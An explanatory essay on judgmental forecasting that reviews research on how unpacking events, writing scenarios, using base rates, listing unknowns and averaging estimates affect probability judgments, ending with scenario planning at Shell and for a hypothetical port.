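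In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, participants chose between two answers, so a reason against one was a reason for the other. When someone writes five scenarios and rates them separately, raising the probability of one doesn't automatically lower the others. This difference may explain why arguing the opposite looks helpful in those experiments, while scenario writing looks harmful in the studies discussed here.

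### When a longer list lowers the probability

Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) recounts a 2004 experiment that contradicts support theory.

In that experiment, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "disease". The listed illnesses kill relatively few people, and thinking about them may have drawn attention away from the common causes of death. Something similar happened when Hirt and colleagues had students explain a win by the Clippers, a very weak team. Weak examples of an event seem to lower the probability people give it.

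The number of items on the list may also matter, whatever they are. Fox and Rottenstreich proposed in 2003 that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust for what they know. Someone choosing between "break-up" and "survival" for a country would start at 50% for break-up, but would start at 75% if the list had three kinds of break-up and one kind of survival. The less she knows about the country, the less she can adjust, so the list would matter most for unfamiliar events.

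The probability from the shorter description may still be wrong. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people saw a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Someone who thinks only of "break-up" may also be overlooking real dangers, in which case listing them would improve her forecast. Unpacking experiments often show that two descriptions lead to different answers without showing which answer is closer to the truth.

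Dividing an event into steps tends to lower its estimated probability, the opposite of the effect of dividing it into routes. If one path to a country's break-up has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the sequence has a probability of 33%. But the country may also break up in a way that skips some of those steps. The Project Cyclops report, a NASA study from the early 1970s on searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, makes this point about the evolution of technological life. Tracing the path on Earth in enough detail can make the estimated probability approach zero, because the estimate leaves out other paths that could have led to much the same result.

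Bilgin and Brenner found in 2008 that unpacking an event into specific possibilities affects judgments about the far future more than judgments about the near future. The forecasts that take longest to resolve may therefore also be the most sensitive to how someone divides up the possibilities.

### Totals above 100% without vivid stories

Random error, as well as vividness, could make probabilities add up to more than 100%. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that people reason roughly according to probability theory but make random errors when they recall evidence. These errors push small probabilities up and large ones down, since someone who should say 5% has far more room to err upwards than downwards. The errors cancel on average when there are two opposite outcomes, but accumulate when there are several, most of which have low probabilities.

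*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a related account, in which a person imagines a number of cases, counts how often the outcome occurs, and moves the result towards 50% because she has imagined so few. With N imagined cases and an adjustment of strength α, an outcome whose true probability is p gets an average estimate of

$$\hat{p}=\frac{Np+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

If exactly one of M outcomes must happen, the total of their estimated probabilities exceeds 100% by (M − 2)α/(N + 2α). With eight imagined cases (N = 8) and α = 1, five outcomes with a true probability of 20% each get estimates of 26%, for a total of 130%. Two outcomes with true probabilities of 20% and 80% get estimates of 26% and 74%, which add up to 100%.

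On either account, a forecaster who rates a list of five outcomes will give probabilities that total more than 100%, even without writing any stories. But random error can't easily explain Carroll's results, because his students' predictions depended on which outcome they had imagined. Both processes probably operate, so a study of scenario writing needs a comparison group that rates the same outcomes without writing anything. Otherwise the length of the list may account for some of the apparent effect of imagination.

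### Experts on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and describes the results in chapter seven of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various futures in two exercises, one on the possible disintegration of Canada and the other on the Japanese economy. Tetlock compared the probabilities they gave before and after the exercises.

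According to the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib account of the chapter, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for the Canadian futures was 158%. The experts had considered increasingly specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta drifting towards the United States, and each seemed plausible while they were thinking about it. They don't seem to have lowered their other probabilities to compensate.

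A total of 158% must be wrong, whatever happens to Canada. If each possible future had a ticket that paid $100 when that future occurred, an expert who trusted her probabilities would pay up to $158 for the full set, even though exactly one ticket would pay out. The error can be seen without waiting for an outcome, which is rare in long-range forecasting. But the total doesn't show which of the probabilities are too high.

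Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* compares foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own, with hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercise affected them more than it affected hedgehogs. It also affected specialists more than people forecasting outside their field. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that scenarios of change gained more probability than scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detailed scenarios increased the excess.

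Open-minded specialists were probably the worst affected because they were so good at imagining scenarios. A fox takes strange possibilities seriously, and a specialist knows enough to make them convincing. A hedgehog whose theory rules out the break-up of Canada can dismiss such a scenario at once. Tversky and Koehler also found that totals rise further above 100% when people have evidence that fits several possibilities, which may be another reason. A specialist on Canada knows many facts about regional resentment that would fit almost any kind of break-up, and she may count them again for each one.

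The exercise also seems to have made the forecasts less accurate, since by Caplan's account the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes this evidence as limited, and two countries are too few to measure calibration. Canada held together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If a few tens of thousands of them had voted differently, the experts who took break-up seriously could have seemed right.

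A stronger reason to expect worse forecasts is that Tetlock's experts already gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. An exercise that mostly raises the probability they assign to change would add to that error. Foxes normally do well partly because they expect less change than hedgehogs, so a scenario exercise could take away one of their main advantages.

Hedgehogs, the more dogmatic group, forecast worse than foxes overall and were slower to change their minds after being wrong. They resisted these scenarios because they resist most ideas that don't fit their theories, including the correct ones. Tetlock's results count against having people build many detailed stories and then rate them, but they don't show whether a brief search for objections would do the same harm.

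### Imagining different pasts

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways past events might have turned out differently. A covering law is a general rule that someone uses to explain a particular event, for example that nuclear weapons deter great powers from fighting each other. Experts who were committed to such a law, and who liked to settle on an explanation, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

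In one of the experiments, experts judged how likely a peaceful or a more violent ending to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been as it unfolded. Those who first divided the violent endings into more specific kinds, such as a local clash or a wider war, gave violent endings higher probabilities. The exercise could make experts less fixed in their view of the past, but it again led them to assign probabilities that added up to too much. LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's book, experts who imagined alternative histories gave them probabilities totaling well above 100%, and foxes made this error most.

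However, imagining a war could reduce hindsight bias and move experts closer to what a reasonable observer would have believed in October 1962. LeCompte also reports that experts remembered their own earlier forecasts more accurately when they thought back to the conditions at the time. Tetlock had the original forecasts on record, so he could check those recollections. There is no such record of the correct probability of war in 1962, so the Cuban experiment can show that judgments are inconsistent but not how far each one is from the truth.

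### Rescaling the probabilities

Someone who favors scenarios might reply that a total of 158% is only an arithmetic problem, which she can fix by dividing every probability by 1.58. That makes the total 100% and turns a judged 40% into about 25%. The correction is easy, doesn't require knowing any outcomes, and keeps the forecasts in the same order of likelihood.

But rescaling lowers every probability in proportion, including those that the exercise never inflated. Suppose an expert gives a country an 80% chance of survival and divides the other 20% equally among three ways it could break up. She then writes a scenario for each break-up and raises its probability to 26%, but leaves survival at 80%. Her probabilities now total 158%. The table shows two ways to correct this. Its last two columns give her Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors for all four outcomes, so lower is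 better.

| Forecast | Survival | Each route to break-up | All break-ups | Score if the country survives | Score if it breaks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenarios | 80% | 6.7% | 20% | 0.05 | 1.52 |
| After, uncorrected | 80% | 26% | 78% | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| Divided by 1.58 | 50.6% | 16.5% | 49.4% | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 14.5 points subtracted from each | 65.5% | 11.5% | 34.5% | 0.16 | 1.24 |

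Dividing each probability by 1.58 makes her forecast coherent, but it leaves break-up at 49%, up from 20%, and survival almost 30 points lower, although she never found a reason to doubt it. If the country survives, she scores worse than if she had left the total at 158%. Subtracting the same amount from each outcome is safer. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. For a list like this one, equal subtraction produces that alternative as long as no probability falls below zero. But break-up is still at 34.5%, well above where she started, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether the scenarios justified the increase.

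Tetlock's experts faced the same choice when he pointed out their error. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative weights they had given the scenarios. The foxes therefore corrected the total but kept much of the exercise's effect on their judgment. This would be sensible if the scenarios had taught them something, but a mistake if the scenarios had merely become easy to imagine.

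Rescaling can't correct distortions that leave the total at 100%. A forecaster who writes only one scenario, about a break-up, may raise the probability of a break-up from 20% to 40% and lower survival to 60%. Her probabilities still add up to 100%, but the explanation effect may have doubled her estimate for a break-up. Rescaling also assumes that the list of outcomes is complete. If she has left out a fourth way for the country to break up, making the other outcomes add up to 100% gives the missing one no chance.

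She could instead set the overall probability of a break-up before writing any scenarios, then divide it among the routes. A vivid story about one province could then lower the probability of the other routes but not the probability of survival. If a scenario revealed a danger she had overlooked, she would have to reconsider the overall figure and explain why. She would also need a way to choose the initial figure that didn't depend on how easily she could picture a break-up.

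## The case that overconfidence needs a different remedy

A forecaster can base her initial estimate on how often similar things have happened. People who prefer this remedy to writing scenarios argue that neglected alternatives are only one cause of overconfidence, and often not the main one. Someone may know that a project could fail but not know how often such projects fail, or she may not notice how little she knows about this one. Thinking of more ways it could fail won't solve either problem.

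### Starting from a base rate

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes a hypothetical woman whose relative invites her to invest in an online business. The business reminds her of famous companies that also began in a garage, so she is optimistic. She doesn't think of the similar businesses that failed, because she never heard of most of them.

Some invented numbers show what a base rate adds. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such businesses succeed, and that 6 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures have an impressive founder. Of the 24 businesses with an impressive founder, 6 succeed, so a business like this one has a 25% chance. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds of success for all such businesses by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common impressive founders are among successes than among failures:

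$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{6/10}{18/90}=\frac{1}{9}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}$$

Odds of 1 to 3 are the same as a 25% chance.

An investor who relies on her impression of the founder might put a business's chance of success at 70%. If she then argues the opposite, she may think of a richer competitor and an unreliable supplier, and lower her estimate to 55%. If three in four such businesses fail, her Brier score over many of them would average 0.39 at 70%, 0.28 at 55% and 0.19 at the base rate of 25%, so her objections help, but the base rate helps more. She can't learn the failure rate from objections that all come from thinking about this one business. They also give her no way of knowing when she has lowered her estimate enough. Another hour of objections might take her to 25% or to 5%.

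An investor needs evidence about the founder as well as a base rate, because her forecasts would have no resolution if she gave every business the same 10% chance. She also has to decide which businesses are similar enough to include in the base rate. If she includes only those with impressive founders, she can't use the founder as evidence again. When an event has few precedents, a base rate may be as hard to justify as a scenario.

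### Imagining delays and ignoring them

People often have a base rate available and don't use it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. They imagine how their plan will unfold instead of recalling how long similar tasks took them, and they explain past delays in ways that make those delays seem irrelevant. *Backward planning*, a later paper, adds that people simplify the plans they imagine, leaving out less central details.

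If people imagine only success, it seems sensible to have them imagine delays as well. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this with students who had an assignment due within three weeks. Each student described a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for the work, then predicted when they would actually finish.

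The realistic descriptions were much like the best-case ones. Students who described the worst case said that if it came true they would finish about 0.7 days late, but they still predicted finishing 1.4 days early. Their predictions did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Across all three groups, no student expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. On average, students expected to finish 1.35 days early and actually finished almost exactly at the deadline.

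In a second experiment, students described three different ways the work could go. Only the first description was significantly related to their final prediction. Among the students whose finishing times Newby-Clark and colleagues could obtain, the third description was nearly accurate on average. It implied finishing 0.94 days early, and they finished 0.98 days early, but their final predictions averaged 1.79 days early.

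This is hard to explain as a failure to consider alternatives, since the students had just described them. They did find the more pessimistic descriptions less plausible. But when other students wrote about filing their tax returns, a plausible account of things going badly affected their predictions no more than an implausible one.

The researchers then showed these tax accounts to a new group of students, who predicted when the writers would file. Readers of optimistic accounts expected the return 20.4 days before the deadline, but the writers filed 10.9 days before it. Readers of pessimistic accounts expected it 6.1 days before, but the writers filed 13.4 days before. So the writers ignored pessimistic scenarios about their own work, while the readers trusted whichever scenario they saw too much. A record of when people usually file might have helped both groups.

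Newby-Clark and colleagues think the students with assignments disregarded bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacles. The finding may therefore apply only to forecasts about one's own work. Imagining a result of the 1976 election did change the expectations of Carroll's students, who had no control over it. The students with assignments also predicted dates rather than probabilities, so the experiments show that they were too optimistic but did not measure their calibration.

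### Listing what one does not know

In *Known Unknowns*, Daniel Walters, Philip Fernbach, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman argue that people are often overconfident because they overlook missing evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, most American observers didn't know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have wanted the world to think he had weapons of mass destruction, or to think he didn't. Noticing this gap should make an observer less sure of both answers without giving her a reason to favour either. It therefore moves her towards even odds (50% with two possible answers, 25% with four) rather than towards the other side, as an opposing argument would.

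In Walters and colleagues' first study, 134 students answered general-knowledge questions and, for three of them, listed their reasons for feeling more or less confident. They later rated how much each reason concerned something they didn't know. Students whose reasons were more about unknowns were less overconfident. How strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer, as judged by two other people, did not significantly predict overconfidence, which fits poorly with the view that overconfidence comes from one-sided evidence. But students who already felt unsure may have mentioned more unknowns, so the researchers then assigned the exercise at random.

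In one experiment, 254 people answered eight questions with four possible answers each, such as which of four cars has the largest engine. After choosing an answer, one group wrote two reasons for an answer they had rejected. Another group listed two things they didn't know that would have helped them choose. A third group did neither.

| | No exercise | Reasons for a rejected answer | Missing facts |
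|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 61.1% | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Share correct | 37.6% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 23.5 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

Considering another answer did not lower confidence, but it led people to better answers, perhaps because some realised that the other answer was right and switched. Listing missing facts lowered confidence. It also seems to have raised the share of correct answers, which accounted for nearly half of the fall in overconfidence, though this rise was not statistically significant. Both groups were still badly overconfident, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance.

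The third study is more useful because it separates topics on which people are usually overconfident from those on which they are not. Its 250 participants answered ten two-choice questions without an exercise, then ten more using one of the two exercises. Walters and colleagues drew the questions at random from nine topics, which made an unusually tricky set less likely. Listing missing facts reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Considering the other answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, but this change was not statistically significant.

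On the four subjects where people were normally overconfident, including the calories in food and the atomic weights of elements, listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, such as state populations and the fuel economy of cars, people were normally underconfident by 2.6 points, and listing missing facts raised this only to 3.9. A general warning to be less sure would have lowered confidence on every subject. If listing missing facts lowers confidence only where it is too high, it has a large advantage over most other techniques.

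The evidence for this is suggestive but not firm. The difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance, and on the topics where people were not overconfident, the results do not rule out a harmful fall in confidence of about 6 points. The study also did not establish that listing unknowns reduces overconfidence more than considering the other answer does, although listing unknowns did lower confidence more. The researchers also measured overconfidence as an average, which can be near zero even if someone is overconfident in her 90% answers and underconfident in her 60% answers, because the errors can cancel out.

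People who recommend arguing the opposite could object that the four-answer study did not test their technique. Participants argued for a rejected answer rather than against their own, and a reason for one of three rejected answers provides little information about the other two. Koriat and colleagues got their best result from a longer exercise that covered every reason on both sides.

Listing unknowns also depends on expertise. An intelligence analyst asked what she doesn't know about Iraq's weapons may realise that she has no information about enriched uranium, but someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need it won't list it. Walters and colleagues expect the exercise to help only people who know enough to recognise what is missing. For events decades away, even experts may not know which facts will matter.

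### Spreading probability over every outcome

Many forecasts concern a quantity or a date, which has no single opposite to argue for. Soll and colleagues cite a study in which chief financial officers forecast American stock returns over nine years. Their 80% ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time, although the officers presumably knew a great deal about the economy.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed dividing all possible values into boxes, such as 40 to 49 degrees and 50 to 59 degrees, and having people give each box a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This makes people consider extreme values they might otherwise ignore. The researchers then calculate a 90% range by starting with the most probable box and adding its neighbours until the total probability reaches 90%.

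In their first experiment, 103 people predicted the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. When people gave 90% ranges directly, 74% contained the actual temperature. Ranges calculated from the boxes contained it 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from 90%. The actual temperatures were all between 67 and 73 degrees, so this was close to a test on a single outcome. A later experiment, which used the years in which 16 American presidents were first elected, is a better test of calibration. Ranges from the boxes contained the right year 77% of the time, which is well short of 90% but a big improvement on the 54% for ranges people gave directly.

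Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the boxes had widened the ranges. Someone who sees a box for 100 to 109 degrees may feel she ought to put something in it, even if she thinks that temperature is impossible. They therefore ran ten preregistered studies that measured everyone's confidence in the same way.

In one of these studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some spread probabilities over eight ranges of points, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Everyone then gave the probability that their prediction was within five points of the actual score. Only 38% of the predictions were that close, but the average probability was about 60%. Fans who had spread probabilities over the eight ranges gave an average about 4 percentage points higher than those who had done neither,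 so the exercise made them more overconfident.

The other studies used more sports results and questions about other people's preferences, such as how many survey respondents would choose pizza over pasta. In eight of the nine studies that included people who did no exercise, those who used the boxes gave average probabilities about 2 to 5 points higher, though the difference was not always significant. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. Asking people for their second- and third-best guesses didn't lower their confidence either.

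Most participants put more than half their probability into the three boxes nearest their own prediction. Seeing how little probability they had given the other boxes may have convinced them that they were right. In follow-up studies, most people who became more confident said that the task had made their prediction seem more likely or the alternatives less plausible. The students who became surer of a Portland win after trying to explain a Clippers win may have reacted similarly.

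The two sets of results are compatible. Hu and Simmons also found in most of their comparisons that ranges calculated from the boxes were wider than ranges people gave directly. People can put most of their probability near their best guess, which makes them more confident in it, and still put a little in distant boxes, which widens the range. The boxes may well improve the calibration of a range that a forecaster has to publish, even if some of the extra width comes from the form and not from her beliefs, but they will probably mislead her about how far to trust her best guess.

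The number of boxes also affects the result. When Haran and colleagues divided the same temperature scale into 20 boxes instead of 10, people gave probabilities to more boxes, but their ranges were narrower. The researchers' claim that the exercise makes people think more broadly afterwards is also in doubt. In the study of presidents, people who had used the boxes later gave wider ranges without them, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this in a separate test.

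### Averaging two estimates

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed using the opposite view as a second estimate instead of a correction to the first. In their method, dialectical bootstrapping, a person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, makes another estimate on that basis, and averages the two. According to Soll and colleagues, averaging usually works better than trying to pick the better estimate, partly because people are not very good at telling which is better. Averaging two estimates by one person typically improves accuracy about half as much as averaging estimates by two people.

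Suppose an event happened in 1850, and someone guesses first 1820 and then 1870. Her guesses are wrong by 30 and 20 years, but their average, 1845, is wrong by only 5. If her second guess had been 1840, the average would have been 1830, which is wrong by 20 years, the same as the average error of the two guesses. The error of the average is never larger than the average error of the guesses, and it is smaller when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. They are more likely to do so if she assumes her first guess is wrong before making the second, because this leads her to draw on different evidence.

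But she can improve her estimate without knowing how wide a range to put around it. Suppose 90% of her first guesses are within 40 years of the truth, and averaging reduces that distance to 35 years. If she gives 90% ranges that extend 15 years either side, they will still be far too narrow. She might even narrow them further when her two guesses agree, although she may have made the same mistake twice. By contrast, Haran and colleagues found that their boxes improved calibration but brought the midpoints of the ranges no closer to the truth.

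Averaging probabilities can make forecasts more accurate but worse calibrated. Suppose someone makes two estimates on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each estimate gives 80% to one answer, and that answer is right 80% of the time, so both sets are perfectly calibrated. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, they will both favour the right answer on about 64 questions and the wrong one on about 4, and they will disagree on about 32.

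When the two estimates agree, their average is 80%, but the favoured answer is right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 50%, as it should be. Her Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.13, but she becomes underconfident, and her calibration term rises from 0 to about 0.014. Two estimates by the same person are rarely this independent, so the effect would usually be smaller. For someone who starts out overconfident, the same shift towards 50% could improve calibration.

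### Combining the remedies

Defenders of arguing the opposite can reply that a forecaster could combine methods by starting from a base rate, looking for reasons why this case might differ, and listing what she doesn't know before settling on a probability. Walters and colleagues suggest that considering both unknowns and alternatives may work better than either alone, but they did not test this. They also think a concrete alternative may be more useful for persuading someone else, because one person can't easily tell what another has overlooked.

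Forecasting tournaments have tested probability training that mixes several remedies, but experiments that isolate one combination seem to be rare. Hu and Simmons ran two such experiments, in which basketball fans and other online volunteers predicted how many points a team would score. Some participants ticked every range of scores they thought possible, then assigned probabilities to the ranges. Their confidence was about 5 points higher than that of people who did neither task, and about the same as that of people who only assigned probabilities. Ticking ranges alone had no significant effect. More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to ranges they had not ticked as possible, which supports the suspicion that people fill in boxes simply because they are there.

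Buehler and colleagues got a more encouraging result in one of their 1994 studies of completion times. They had people work out when they would finish a task if they finished it at their usual time, and then write a scenario, based on past experience, in which that happened. People's predictions became less biased. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that either the past experience or the scenario could have been responsible. Since pessimistic scenarios had no effect in their own experiments, the past experience probably accounts for most of the improvement, though writing the scenario may have made it harder for people to dismiss their record as irrelevant. To find out, a researcher would have to compare people who used only their record, only a scenario, both or neither, and check their predictions against when they finished.

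## The case that scenarios serve preparation rather than prediction

Some scenario planners reject the Brier score as a test of their work. They write scenarios for situations where history is a poor guide and, in their view, nobody can predict well. They hope a set of contrasting futures will help an organisation notice change early and choose plans that would work under several outcomes.

Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work at Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Most forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, which works until a major shift, when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A forecaster who is right in many quiet years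 and badly wrong in one crisis can still have a good Brier score, even though her employer may not survive the crisis.

In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (2009), Wright and Goodwin make a more limited case for using scenarios when events are rare or unprecedented and nobody can produce well-calibrated probabilities or check their calibration. They accept that an organisation with well-calibrated probabilities should use them, even if the range of possible outcomes is wide. Their main worry is the event nobody thinks of, which in effect gets a probability of zero. Scottish textile producers, for instance, saw other Scottish companies as their main competitors when foreign companies were the more serious threat, so better estimates of which Scottish company would do best wouldn't have helped them.

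### Building scenarios and testing plans

Suppose a port authority is deciding whether to build a container terminal. In Wright and Goodwin's procedure, its planners first choose a question and a time horizon, such as the port's profits over the next 30 years. They list the social, technological, economic, ecological and political forces that could affect the answer, and separate what is already fixed from what is uncertain. They then draw arrows from causes to effects to group the forces into largely independent clusters.

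Next they pick the two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty. For the port, these might be whether trade grows and whether a rival port expands. Two outcomes for each give four combinations. For each combination, the planners write a story that starts in the present and explains how events led to that end. They may also work out how customers, regulators and competitors would react. They then test the port's plans, which they have kept out of the stories until this point. The table shows invented profits in millions of dollars.

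| Plan | Trade grows, rival stays small | Trade grows, rival expands | Trade stagnates, rival stays small | Trade stagnates, rival expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large terminal | 900 | 300 | −100 | −500 |
| Small terminal, with land for expansion | 500 | 250 | 50 | −50 |
| No terminal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner would probably favour the small terminal, which makes money in three of the four futures and loses little in the fourth. Wright and Goodwin advise looking for plans that an organisation can scale up or down, that diversify its business, or that it can insure against disaster.

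Wright and Goodwin also think the usual procedure produces too narrow a set of futures. Participants tend to choose economic uncertainties and whatever is in the news, and they leave out events with no visible cause in the present, such as a meteor strike. Wright and Goodwin propose that participants work backwards by imagining a result more extreme than any they have considered, then explaining how it could have come about, and continuing until they can no longer find a plausible explanation. This is close to a premortem, and it draws on a 1989 experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already happened.

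### Shell and the oil crisis

The best-known success story for scenario planning is Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis. Wack's team began with a grid like the port's. Its 1970 scenarios for France combined a large or small supply of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market. Wack came to see such grids as a first step at most, because they contained only uncertainties that were already obvious. When Shell's top managers saw four worldwide scenarios in 1971, they found nothing in them to act on.

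The planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. If Saudi Arabia pumped as much oil as its customers would need, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall. Both therefore had good reason to limit production and let prices rise. Wack called this kind of development predetermined and compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream almost certain within days.

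In September 1972, his team presented six scenarios in two groups. In one group, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975. The other group assumed there would be enough oil, to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of these scenarios required companies to find large new reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance, so if the finds were independent, the probability of success in even four regions would have been below 1%.

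By 1973, the planners had dropped the second group and treated a disruption as certain, leaving open only its timing and severity. This was a confident prediction, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. The prediction was correct, but the crisis came about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed. The scenarios helped the planners reach their forecast and persuade managers of it. However, a single correct forecast provides very little evidence about calibration, and Shell's success supports studying producers' incentives at least as much as it supports writing several scenarios.

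Wack acknowledges that after the 1972 scenario presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were preparing for a disruption. He thinks the 1973 scenarios worked much better, but adds that the events of that October convinced any remaining doubters, too late for them to prepare. He was describing his own work more than a decade later, when hindsight bias could have made the crisis seem easier to foresee.

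Some of the preparation made sense no matter how likely the crisis was. The planners simulated an oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn, which led Shell to prepare for a deeper slump than it otherwise would have. They also wrote scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon.

### Confidence before and after scenario work

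Some planners do claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence, a testable claim about judgment. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker had MBA students choose strategic issues and give confidence ranges around forecasts of related quantities, such as profit margins and market shares. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios.

Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, a price war started by a new competitor may seem more likely than a price war of any kind. A detailed story about a bad year can therefore seem more likely than it is, leading people to widen a range that was too narrow. The two errors cancel out only if they are the same size, which the exercise does not ensure.

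The students' wider ranges were probably an improvement, since most people's ranges are much too narrow. But Schoemaker tested the width of the ranges and the coherence of people's beliefs, and neither shows how often the ranges contained the true value. He also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two or none, then had them forecast quantities such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The researchers could not check the full forecasts against outcomes, because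 the fifty years do not end until about 2046.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished people's stated confidence from the uncertainty implied by their ranges, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the second measure. Someone may feel surer of a forecast because she has a story to support it, yet still give a wide range. Hu and Simmons found a similar split when people spread probabilities over boxes. The MBA students were also working with more familiar quantities.

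A second scenario can strengthen the effect of the first. In the experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts based on a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the scenario they were using, and were more confident in those forecasts. This may be because an ordinary bad year looks worse when compared with a very good one.

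Findings from students reading about murder rates may not apply to executives planning a port. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied experts who were helping American transport agencies plan for the next 30 years. Before a one-day workshop, each expert recommended for or against 15 or 16 investments, such as highways and rail lines, and stated their confidence in each recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. Experts spent the morning on their own scenario and the afternoon hearing about the others, and answered the same questions again after each part.

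The experts changed much of their advice, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At a state transport department, they changed 55% of 343 judgments between the first and last questionnaires. At an ocean port, they changed 69% of 285, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. If these experts were overconfident to begin with, a day of scenario work did not reduce their overconfidence on average.

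The morning session shifted experts' judgments to fit their own scenario. When judgments changed at the port, they became more favourable 63% of the time if the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful there. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so this looks like the bias that Carroll found in his students' election forecasts. Experts who began with the highest confidence changed their judgments less often, only about 36% of the time.

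A third workshop, at a federal agency, supports the planners most directly because it measured what they care about, the plans people choose. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure, both before and after using several scenarios. The least flexible option, committing money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% of choices.

This is encouraging, but the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and without a control group it is hard to know how far the experts were giving the answer they thought was expected. The statistical test also treated 351 choices by 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears. Nobody checked the advice from any of the three workshops against outcomes. That would be difficult even in 30 years, because a recommendation such as "build the rail line" can't turn out to be true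 or false.

Wider evidence that scenario planning works is also limited. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study that linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to do scenario planning in the first place. Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by the foreign-policy think tank fp21. He found strong evidence for training forecasters and for statistical prediction, but little for scenario-based methods. fp21 says this is partly because practitioners have little interest in evaluating their methods, so it treats the limited evidence as a reason for caution, not as proof that scenarios fail.

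### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Critics argue that planners rely on rough probabilities even when they refuse to state them. If the port's four futures are equally likely, the large terminal earns $150 million on average and the small one $187.5 million. If the first future has a 40% chance and the others 20% each, the large terminal earns $300 million on average and the small one $250 million. If the fourth has a 90% chance and the others split the remaining 10% equally, the port should build nothing.

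The planners could use a rule that ignores probabilities, but they would have to decide which one. If they choose the plan with the least bad worst result, they build nothing. If they minimise regret, meaning the most a plan could fall short of the best plan for the same future, they build the small terminal. Its largest shortfall is $400 million, compared with $500 million for the large terminal and $900 million for no terminal.

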